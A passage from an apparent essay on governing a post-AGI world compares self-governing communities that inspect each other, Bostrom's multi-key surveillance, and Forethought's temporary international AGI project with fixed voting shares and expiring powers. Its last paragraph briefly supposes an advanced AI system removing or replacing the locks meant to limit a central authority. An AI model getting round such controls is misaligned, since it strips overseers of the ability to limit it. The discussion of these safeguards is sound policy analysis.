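A third design leaves nearly everything to self-governing communities, which share one minimum rule. None may send self-copying machines out of the solar system before an agreed review, each must admit inspectors from the others, and all must stop trading with a community that refuses. Neighbours notice the laser in January and ask to inspect it in February. The firm's community refuses, and trade stops in April. The firm cannot finish if it still needs imported parts, but if it has stockpiled them, it launches in October. Some communities might also keep trading with it in secret while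 others bear the loss of trade.

This design has no central body that could exceed its powers, but the community with the most ships and sensors would probably decide which suspicions led to action. A majority could also add its own moral views to the minimum rule, and people who disliked the additions would have nowhere else to go.

The self-governing communities would leave people the most room to try different ways of life, which is valuable during a long reflection, but would be the least able to stop a rich and determined actor. Parts of the designs could be combined, with communities making most of their own laws, regional bodies inspecting and voting, and a small central force acting only when three regions ordered it to.

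### Temporary powers and divided keys

A centre is easier to limit if it cannot operate alone. Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that work only when several independent parties give permission, and that show each official only the information the task requires. In the launch example, inspectors might see the laser's design but not the firm's other work. Bostrom leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work, and quotes a warning that a surveillance system would be hard to dismantle once built.

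A central authority's powers can also be temporary. Forethought proposes that several democratic governments run the first AGI project under a temporary agreement with a binding date for renegotiation, as the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. People would design the permanent arrangements later, with more time and better advice. Voting shares would be fixed so that no country could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. The shares would also reflect countries' sizes, because with one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought concedes that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change.

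Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the technology or attack. But if the project gained overwhelming power, those countries could not enforce the assurances, and nobody could make the project give up its powers on the agreed date.

Expiry would be more credible if the centre's equipment stopped working unless several outside bodies renewed their permission. This would work only if the centre could not replace the equipment or remove the locks, which could be difficult to guarantee against an advanced AI system. Also, if the outside bodies could not agree on renewal, the world would lose its protection on a date that every would-be violator knew in advance.
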